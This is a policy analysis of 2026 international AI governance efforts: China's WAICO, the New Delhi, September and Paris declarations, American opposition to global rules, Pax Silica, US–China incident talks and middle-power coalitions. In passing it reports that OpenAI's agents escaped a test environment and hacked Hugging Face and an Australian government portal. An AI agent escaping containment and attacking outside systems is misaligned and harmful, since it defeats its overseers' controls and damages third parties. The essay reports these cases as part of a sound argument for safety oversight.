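China presents itself as the defender of a UN process, while the United States, the other frontier state, rejects global governance of AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and for talks within the UN on an international institution. It asked suppliers of AI products and services to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It also opposed using AI to interfere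 in a country's internal affairs, for example by manipulating public opinion, and opposed monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

The last point is obviously directed at American export controls. The sovereignty language is more useful to other states than its reputation suggests. The duty to obey local law falls on the seller, so a Chinese developer that refused a safety test required by Kenyan law would be acting against its own government's stated position. The objection to interference applies to using AI to interfere. It does not rule out foreigners questioning how China oversees its developers, although Chinese diplomats could stretch it that far.

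China has since created its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) presents WAICO as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes.

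WAICO had 37 members by 7 August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European standards project in China. Thirteen are African, and others include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia. Any state may join, and the organisation says it respects national sovereignty. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance then, so it was too early to tell how much influence a small member would have over the Council.

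WAICO is to run training and joint research, support the UN, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. China is by far the strongest AI supplier among the members, so the matching could become a sales channel for Chinese companies. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending abroad, and leaves open whether members will keep a real choice or end up adopting Chinese standards. A country that now depends on American cloud services would gain a second supplier and some bargaining power by joining, but if it moved its whole health service to Chinese models, it would depend on China instead.

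China's sponsorship of WAICO also seems to weaken its argument for a UN process. If rules are legitimate because every state helps to write them, WAICO, whose founding text was signed by 29 states in Shanghai, has the same flaw as the clubs that China criticises. WAICO is open to new members, but states that arrive after the drafting can only accept or refuse the terms, and advocates of a UN process hoped to give them more say than that.

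### The New Delhi, September and Paris texts

Governments also issued three declarations on AI in 2026, each at or around a meeting with a different set of invitees. The declarations differ most in who is asked to act.

#### The New Delhi declaration and the diffusion charter

Both frontier states endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, along with 88 other states, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. The declaration commits participants to "foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", on how AI could serve humanity (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). On safety, they recognise the importance of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, but the declaration does not require anyone to test a model or report an incident. Most of the other paragraphs "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary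 projects on subjects such as job training, energy use and science.

One of these projects is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration describes it as a voluntary, non-binding framework to promote access to "foundational AI resources" and support local innovation "while respecting national laws". In The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026), Kavita Bhatia, who helps to run India's national AI programme, explains "democratic diffusion" as wider access to computing power, data and ways to deploy systems, so that developing countries become "AI makers" and not "AI takers". *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), published in Organiser, a weekly sympathetic to the Indian government, reports that 22 countries signed the charter, a figure that needs confirmation. Endorsing the declaration, as 90 states did, meant only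 taking note of the charter, not signing it.

#### The September call

On 21 September 2026, during the annual meeting of the General Assembly in New York, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with sufficient access. Governments and regional organisations are asked to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The leaders also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

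Mandatory testing and verification go much further than the New Delhi text, but the wording leaves large gaps. The call for "mandatory" testing is addressed to companies and does not specify which government would require it. The signatories ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. They included no clause on sovereignty, though they wrote that AI must follow international law, which covers non-intervention. They also wanted to strengthen oversight without making access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries.

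Twenty states and the European Commission have signed the call. The Finnish president's page lists 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Straits Times reported the same total, counting Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so a count of national leaders would be different. The call remains open, so the number of signatories may rise.

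The newspaper was less accurate in calling Singapore the only Asian country involved, since Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are also in Asia. Neither the United States nor China signed.

#### The Paris call

President Macron's Paris meeting on 9 November brought companies into the agreement. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories were six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four people from civil society and research organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although their home government did not. No Chinese company signed.

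The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. This could help regulators in countries with no testing institute, who could read the same findings as a regulator in London. The text also refers to making evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions.

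ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes further commitments. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and have ways to shut them down. Governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The participants will study a new mechanism for international cooperation on incidents.

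National authorities keep oversight and set or recognise the safety standards that developers promise to meet. This protects national choice without an explicit principle of sovereignty, but it mainly helps countries that have a competent authority. The heads of state or government of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury Secretary, but none of the four countries is on the published list of signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

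#### The clauses compared

| Text | Signatories | Legal force | Who must act | Sovereignty or non-intervention | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | General Assembly, by consensus | Creates two UN bodies; no duties for national AI policy | Panel, Dialogue and co-chairs | No clause, but Panel reports may not prescribe policy | A topic for discussion; voluntary funding |
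| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN fund; both frontier states | Not binding | Participants jointly, through voluntary projects | "respecting national sovereignty" | Recognises that affordable access matters; no pledge |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, February 2026 | 22 states, according to Organiser | Voluntary and not binding | States that choose to take part | Respect for national laws | Aims to promote access to basic AI resources |
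| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 37 states by 7 August, including China | Treaty that founds an organisation | Council and Secretariat | Respect for national sovereignty, according to SESEC | Training, joint research, matching of buyers and suppliers |
| September call, 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission; neither frontier state | Political statement | Companies, governments and UN members | No clause; AI must follow international law | Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions |
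| Paris call, November 2026 | Six states, ten companies, four people from other organisations; neither frontier state | Political commitments | Developers, researchers and governments | Standards and oversight left to national authorities | Shared repository of test results |

Advocates of the UN can find some of their best evidence in the lists of signatories. Twelve of Africa's 54 states endorsed the New Delhi declaration, two signed the September call and none was among the first signatories in Paris. Malawi signed none of these texts and was not among WAICO's 37 members in August. But it has a seat in the Dialogue and could take part in the 2027 consultations on the same terms as Germany.

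### Whether consensus makes texts too weak to matter

Critics of a universal process expect it to produce texts that require very little, because any state can insist on weaker wording. The New Delhi declaration fits this prediction. It had the widest support of the three 2026 declarations, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The article reported 86 endorsing countries, so four more seem to have joined later. Seven months after the declaration, a much smaller group called for mandatory testing and verification.

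More than consensus changed between the two texts. Sixteen of the 20 states in the September call had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Governments may have asked for more in September because they were more worried. Small groups can also be cautious. The Paris call had only six states, yet the French government's announcement of it included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews.

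Advocates can reply that non-binding texts sometimes come before treaties. In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration of principles on outer space, and much of it became law four years later in the Outer Space Treaty. Non-frontier states could hope for the same if the 2027 consultations produced agreed wording on, say, incident reports.

But that precedent depended on the support of the United States and the Soviet Union, the only two space powers of the time. When powerful states object, a universal forum can still adopt strong rules by vote, but those states can refuse to join. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations and none has joined, so the treaty does not bind them. An AI treaty adopted over American and Chinese objections would probably bind states such as Kenya and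 Norway but no frontier developer.

A UN process is therefore poorly suited to imposing limits on frontier states, which the General Assembly has no power to do anyway. It is better at settling questions on which those states have no strong reason to object, such as common reporting formats, shared testing methods and help for regulators. The framework with annexes that Camelli and de Mooij propose might allow a little more. If negotiators let each state choose which annexes to accept, some could take on strict testing duties without waiting for the rest, and others that had helped draft those duties could join later. Much would depend on money. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* ties the success of the new bodies to independence, resources and wide participation, but the resolution supplied no new funds.

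### Whether a sovereignty clause protects the wrong states

A clause that protects every state equally may most benefit the states that build frontier AI. Kenya, for example, might ask in the Dialogue how China checks that its developers' models cannot help someone make a biological weapon. China could answer that supervising its companies is a domestic matter, and cite the New Delhi declaration's words on national sovereignty. The United States, which endorsed the same words, could answer the same way about OpenAI. Kenya has no frontier developer to shield from questions, but a failure at a foreign one could harm its people.

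The clause has very little legal value for a frontier state, because questions, criticism and published test results are not coercion. A government can also refuse to answer questions without it. The clause's value is mainly diplomatic, because a government can use it to present a refusal as based on a principle that the questioner has also accepted.

The clause can also help states that import AI. If sovereignty means that suppliers must obey local law, as in China's 2023 initiative, Kenya can require test results before a Chinese or American model goes on sale, and China would have little basis for calling this interference. Kenya would get the results from the developer without having to ask the Chinese government. This works only if the developer wants to sell in Kenya, and it doesn't address models that a company uses internally or accidents during training.

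In those cases, a state needs a treaty in which the frontier state accepts reporting or inspection. A general clause on sovereignty in the same treaty would not normally cancel a specific duty to report, but a frontier state could cite it to argue for reading the duty narrowly.

Negotiators could prevent much of this by defining exactly what the clause protects. It might state that no international body may direct a country's laws on how people use AI, much as the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement denies that organisation's staff any power over national law. A second sentence could add that reports of serious incidents and independent tests of the most capable models do not count as interference. This would protect governments that fear outside control while removing frontier states' easiest excuse for secrecy.

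The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the consultations around it are an obvious place to propose such wording. The United Nations has named the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Either frontier state could block consensus on the second sentence, but it would have to object openly, in front of the countries where its companies hope to sell.

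## The case against global rules, and the United States' partnerships

The United States opposes global rules on AI, whatever their wording. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), and added, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly." He called AI "almost completely good" but accepted that its "bad elements" needed careful management.

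Trump used the term "super intelligence", which The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes as his administration's official name for AI. His refusal therefore covered much more than a ban on superintelligence as the MIRI draft defines it, and would extend even to a global rule on hospital software.

American officials had already taken this position at the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy.

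### Why American officials oppose global rules

Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes Trump as calling AI the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, everyone loses a great deal when a rule delays it. Under national rules, if Japan regulates lightly and the EU strictly, other governments can see which approach works better. Under a worldwide rule, no country would be trying a different approach that could show the rule was a mistake.

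Officials also object to giving power to people voters cannot remove. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a council could amend the treaty without the other parties' agreement. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complains that international bodies have backed burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance technology.

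Rivalry with China is another argument against global rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. A global limit might also bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, since American courts and newspapers are more likely to expose a breach. China also has leverage over the supply chain. In 2024 it refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in Al Bayan's *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة* (2026), an Emirati opinion article. American officials think a group of trusted states can reduce dependence on China faster than a forum in which China has a veto.

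This case is persuasive against a powerful world regulator but much weaker against a narrow duty to test the largest models or report accidents. Such a duty would not affect most AI, and national authorities could carry it out. The point about accountability also supports global rules. OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government portal, and Australians cannot vote out the officials in Washington who oversee OpenAI.

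Sovereignty also does not support Trump's statement that "we won't allow that to happen". A sovereign state may refuse to join a treaty, but it has no right to stop other states, such as Norway and Kenya, from making one. If the United States used tariffs or chip licences to stop them, it would take away the freedom of choice that its officials defend. Trump did not explain the phrase, and he may only have meant that no global regime could work without the United States.

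### Complete AI systems for export

The American government offers other countries a choice of American suppliers in place of global rules. A July 2025 executive order created a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and say who would build, own and run the data centres. The Commerce Department, working with other departments, picks the proposals to support, and federal agencies can then help with loans, guarantees or technical advice.

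For a country with few engineers, this may be more useful than a licence to buy chips. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could buy a working service and hold one group of companies responsible for it. But the order also aims to spread American AI standards and governance models around the world, so the buyer may get some American rules too, though it would at least have consented to them. Like other executive orders, this one gives nobody a right to enforce it, so a foreign buyer's protection depends on what it can get written into its contract.

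### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative that began in December 2025 and covers the minerals, energy, chip factories, data centres and transport that AI systems depend on. Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) lists reducing "coercive dependencies" among its aims. According to VOA (2026), the American government's foreign broadcaster, the State Department uses this term to mean reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country. The EU, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026. At the time, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, expected membership to reach 24.

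Helberg presents Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. According to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, he thinks the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" can push states into paying for inefficient copies of what others already have. In an essay quoted in Freilich's *Pax Silica*, he describes a coalition in which one partner contributes computing power, another raw materials and a third talent. He has a point about cost. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity, and few countries could keep buying new generations at that price.

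His partners still use the word "sovereignty". Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, calls the arrangement "Collaborative Sovereignty" in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The European Commission signed the founding declaration about three weeks after it proposed its own package on technological sovereignty, and Corriere Comunicazioni's *Pax Silica, la mossa Ue sui chip* (2026) treats the two as parts of one industrial policy. By contrast, infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, translated from the French site Mediapart, argues that membership confirms that the EU is a technological periphery of Washington.

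### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text. After a preamble on economic security and supply chains, the declaration defines two terms.

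"Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains and meet one of two conditions. Either hostile actors who obtained them would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage" over the participants, or their unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the participants' security. "Critical infrastructure" means the physical and digital systems behind those supply chains, including ports, communications, energy and logistics platforms, whose disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm. A footnote adds that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence", so the signatories did not all use the same term.

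The signatories call protecting these things "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. A State Department note proposes five, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security of AI itself. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the groups were still proposals three days after the signing, and that members had discussed what the groups might deliver within six months.

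Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* describes the declaration as a non-binding political understanding that assigns no money and guarantees no member a share of chip production or data centres. The declaration also has no voting rule, complaints procedure or exit clause.

A member could therefore still pass a strict AI law. Singapore could require every developer to submit its strongest models for testing without contradicting the text. American officials could object in the group on pro-innovation policy, but that group has no power over a member's parliament. In a separate, more direct statement at the June meeting in Washington, 35 signatories, including industry representatives as well as states, promised to promote regulation favourable to innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

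The declaration is more likely to affect whom members buy from. The signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies against "undue access, influence, or control". If India wanted Chinese equipment for a port that handles chip shipments, the other members could ask it to reconsider, because the port would fall within the definition of critical infrastructure. India could lawfully refuse, but it might worry about its next order of American chips.

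The definition of sensitive technologies may also cover open models, since it includes software whose misuse could pose significant risks. An Indian laboratory that publishes its model's weights authorises their transfer but not every later use. According to Al Bayan's article, members are expected to negotiate next over which technologies need protection and the terms on which equipment, knowledge and capital may move. Those talks will probably affect a member's autonomy more than the declaration does.

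Key4biz reports that Brussels had reservations about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the EU's freedom to regulate. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reports that Helberg nevertheless expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week. Their signatures remain unconfirmed. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still described the signatories on 24 November as the United States and nine others.

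Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the September call for control, which includes mandatory testing. They evidently saw no conflict between seeking international safety rules and joining an American supply group, and the texts themselves do not conflict. The Chinese newspaper cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers are "joining everything". This is a sensible way to keep options open while the commitments are weak, but it will be harder if the September call leads to an institution with authority over American companies, which Trump has promised to oppose.

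### The talks between the United States and China

The American government rejects global rules but is negotiating with China, its main rival, about AI risks. On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other of serious AI incidents. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, describes a system for incidents that threaten national security. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks had left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet answered. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on the system when they met at the White House later that month.

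Bessent expected more from their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". But according to people who spoke to Reuters, the alert system was still not operating days before the summit, and senior officials were simply contacting one another.

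Bessent announced only one result afterwards. On 20 November he told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, so the claim rests on one American official's account, and nobody outside the two governments can check what "involved" means. No published text from Shenzhen sets out an exchange of testing methods either.

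Other states do not take part in these talks. They still benefit if the talks prevent a war or a panic, and they give up nothing in return. But no public commitment obliges either government to pass a warning on to them. If an American company's agents attacked another Australian portal, the United States might alert China but not Australia. By contrast, the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl, requires a state to warn any country that the radiation may reach. Non-frontier states could ask for a similar rule on AI incidents without asking to join the talks, and it would restrict American developers very little.

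### What protects the partners

The United States invokes sovereignty to shield itself from outside rules. This position also protects its partners, since no global body would tell India or Japan how to regulate. But a supplier they depend on poses a greater risk to them than a global body would. The US government decides what Amazon, Google and Microsoft may export, so a country that can choose freely among the three still depends on one government.

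The San Francisco signatories support coordinated efforts against "economic coercion" without naming a culprit. Read literally, that would cover an American tariff threat as well as a Chinese restriction on minerals. However, the definition of sensitive technologies concerns leverage held by "hostile actors", and partners have no procedure for complaining about one another. The declaration also doesn't promise continued supply or give members anything like the commercial treaty that helped Nicaragua against the American embargo.

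The day after the signing, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. A partner that hosts such centres can lose business because of a decision made in Washington. Access to the chips may be worth that loss, but the partner has no assurance about the next decision. For that, it would need a binding agreement with a notice period and a promise that supply will not depend on unrelated domestic laws.

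### Whether a promise of restraint could be believed

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a more extreme form of this problem. In their scenario, the United States builds AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling" them. They doubt that this will be technically possible. But a rival that feared being trampled might attack first, so they ask how the United States could convincingly promise not to trample others.

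Suppose a government gains G by breaking its promise, loses C only if it breaks it, and has already given up S to look peaceful. It ends up with G − C − S if it breaks the promise and −S if it keeps it. S is the same either way, so a purely self-interested government keeps its word only if C is greater than G. An aggressive government would willingly give up S to avoid a war while it built up its lead.

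The penalty C is hard to set high enough. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and other states may no longer be able to punish that country. Leaders are also replaced or change their minds, so a sincere promise from one president is weak evidence of what the next will do.

The paper proposes writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A model trained on such a document might refuse to help an official manipulate a foreign election. The government could also set public procedures for changing the principles, require an audit whenever someone removes them and tightly limit access to altered versions. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more oversight of secret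 weapons programmes, covert action and first strikes.

Outsiders would have trouble checking any promise that depends on how the models behave. Developers cannot yet make models follow a specification reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. A foreign government would also have to know that no secret model existed. Patell and Guest accept that no single measure would be enough, but think several together might reassure a rival that was already unsure whether the United States could or would dominate it.

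A promise to respect partners' policy autonomy is in one respect easier to believe than a promise to respect their survival, because there is less to gain from breaking it. The gain from forcing Australia to drop a testing law is tiny compared with the gain from dominating the world, so lost sales and damaged alliances could outweigh it. But smaller promises are also easier to break quietly. A sovereignty principle built into an AI model would not protect Australia from an official who withdrew an export licence, because the official would not need AI to do that.

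A more useful idea for partners is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest placing large numbers of AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control, while American users continue to use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke the agreement. They admit that the United States seems very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today. The 5-gigawatt American-Emirati AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi might give its host a little of this leverage, although nobody has presented it as escrow. The United States could also respond to a seizure by withholding the next generation of chips.

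## The case for pooling the strength of non-frontier states

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together, arguing that stronger states would otherwise coerce them one by one. The European Council on Foreign Relations soon applied this argument to AI and adapted his line that countries without a seat at the table end up on the menu.

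Supporters of pooling think a state's policy autonomy depends on what others would lose by quarrelling with it. Kenya can require foreign developers to submit their models for testing, but a developer that dislikes the rule can leave Kenya and hardly notice the lost sales. If thirty countries had the same rule, leaving them all would be expensive. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration have no promise of continued supply, and even a written promise would protect them better if breaking it hurt the United States. Supporters therefore argue that non-frontier states should build up strength together before they negotiate.

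### From Davos to Montreal

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) wants the EU to start a club of middle powers. Members would run joint research into cheaper routes to advanced AI. Countries outside the EU would pay for time in the EU's AI Gigafactories and give Europeans access to their own computers in return. The club would also offer AI to poorer countries, which often have to choose between an American and a Chinese supplier. It would put off common regulation because most of the likely members care more about innovation, so each could keep its own AI law, at least at first.

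Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries would share whatever is too expensive for one country alone, such as large training runs, computing capacity and testing, and each would decide for itself how to use the results. The paper concentrates on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American platforms are less established and buyers care who controls the system. The countries would not try to beat China on price, because China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Their first joint project would build on Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots.

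Other writers prefer smaller groups. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. The Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* gives the example of Indian engineers, low-carbon French computing and Japanese precision hardware.

In October a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts asked Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their summit in Montreal. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, describes the charter as a way to unite democracies in defending their independence and cooperating on essential technologies. He compares it with the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set out principles for the post-war order. Tapscott would add an AI alliance with common technical standards. Each member would still keep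 enough computing power and skilled staff at home to run its hospitals and banks if the alliance broke up.

The summit, which ended on 30 October, produced something narrower. The European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) launches a "Canada-EU Alliance for the Future" and promises joint work on cloud services, computing capacity, data and models. The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026) lists no charter among the results. It does list a nearly finished digital trade agreement and a plan to define by 2027 an "ever-closer association" between Canada and the EU, short of membership. Brender's *Two oaks do not make a forest* (2026) calls the outcome a real achievement, but as the title suggests, a pact between Canada and the EU is not a coalition of middle powers.

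### Shared computing and joint models

The most concrete result for AI was that Canada joined EuroHPC, a partnership in which European countries buy supercomputers together, as its 39th participating state (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). EuroHPC has a budget of €8.2 billion, and Canadian laboratories and companies can now apply for time on its machines, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (2026). One of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, ranks fifth in the world, while Canada's highest-ranked machine is 95th.

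This is a good bargain for researchers, and a small country could join on similar terms if it could pay its share. It also gives some protection if a cloud company cuts off one member, because another member's machines could run the most urgent services. It gives much less protection if the United States stops selling chips to the whole group. Even Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Clubic reports that Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Politico that sharing computers was one of the most obvious first steps for middle powers but left them dependent on the United States.

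A jointly developed model also gives these states leverage, because a supplier cannot demand much from a customer who has an acceptable substitute. The substitute only has to be good enough that a health ministry could switch to it without closing hospitals, even if it is worse than the best American system.

Only a few states could contribute much to such a model, but they include more than the usual European candidates. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, according to ministry figures cited by Brookings. Brookings also describes how competing manufacturers can improve a shared model by each training it on their own premises, so that their raw data never leaves the factory.

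### Open models

Open models are the cheapest substitute and the only one that a poor state can use without joining any group or agreement. Hindustan Times argues that if the United States restricted its models or chips, a bloc of middle powers could threaten to switch to open models, and both superpowers would then offer better terms.

The threat to switch to an open model is believable only if that model is nearly as good and the buyer has engineers who can run it. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so switching might only replace one dependence with another. Chatham House, a London think tank, makes a similar point about relying on models from DeepSeek and Meta. The developer also decides alone whether the next version will be open.

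Non-frontier states could solve that problem by paying for open models themselves, as Tapscott suggests. The United States would probably resist if those models came close to the frontier. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht imagined a coalition that published a comparable model four months after each American release. Terrorists would then have the same capabilities after four months, and American companies would have only that long to earn back what they had spent.

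### Joint purchasing and large markets

Countries can pool their purchases of chips or of everything else. A joint order for chips achieves little while demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. The coalition's best selling point is that Nvidia does not want to depend on a few American customers. Brookings also proposes joint reserves of chips. A reserve equal to a year's purchases would keep members' capacity from shrinking during a one-year embargo, though by the end they would be using older chips than everyone else.

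General public procurement is a much larger resource. Public bodies in the EU buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories. If they spent 0.5% of that on AI from coalition suppliers, it would come to €10 billion a year. Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and open those contracts to one another's companies. A company with firm orders can borrow money and build before it has a mass market, as Airbus did with its first aircraft.

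This gives the members leverage only after some years, once the new suppliers exist. It may also conflict with a World Trade Organization agreement that limits discrimination against foreign bidders. Brookings recommends making full use of the agreement's security exceptions. Governments defend chip export controls on similar grounds, so a coalition that stretched those exceptions would find it harder to object to the controls.

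Large markets can influence developers sooner. The EU can make testing a condition of sale, and Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. Peru could gain some of this influence by adopting the same testing standard as its neighbours and the EU, since a company that met the standard once could sell in all of those markets. But control over market access gives states no leverage over models that developers keep for themselves, and blocking a model that hospitals rely on harms the country that blocks it. Brookings concludes that regulation without independent capability is only "dependence management".

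### Scarce inputs and who would risk them

Countries have the most leverage when their companies make something that frontier developers cannot quickly replace, such as ASML's machines, the memory in AI chips or the materials for making chips. The United States depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for these goods, and they depend on it for processors and models.

Supporters of pooling disagree about whether to use this leverage. Brookings says that states should not use it to apply pressure, because threats would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Leicht thinks that a coalition trying to build a frontier model would have to threaten to withhold inputs such as Dutch chip-making machines. An unspoken threat may be enough in ordinary times, but it still requires a law that allows the government to stop the exports and a government that might do so. American rules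 also apply to some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Netherlands and Japan don't fully control their own leverage.

Scarce inputs are also the hardest form of strength to share. Suppose the United States threatened Peru with a tariff over its AI law. The Netherlands could help by delaying ASML's exports, but ASML would lose sales and the Netherlands would face the retaliation. The Dutch would need a strong reason to take that risk, and Peru has little to give in return. The EU's anti-coercion regulation gives its members a common procedure for such cases, but Peru is not a member. A coalition that wanted to extend this protection would have to agree beforehand who acts, who decides and how the others share the costs, and none of the proposals does this.

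### Which strategy suits which future

The value of each kind of leverage depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes four scenarios based on whether two variables are high or low. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

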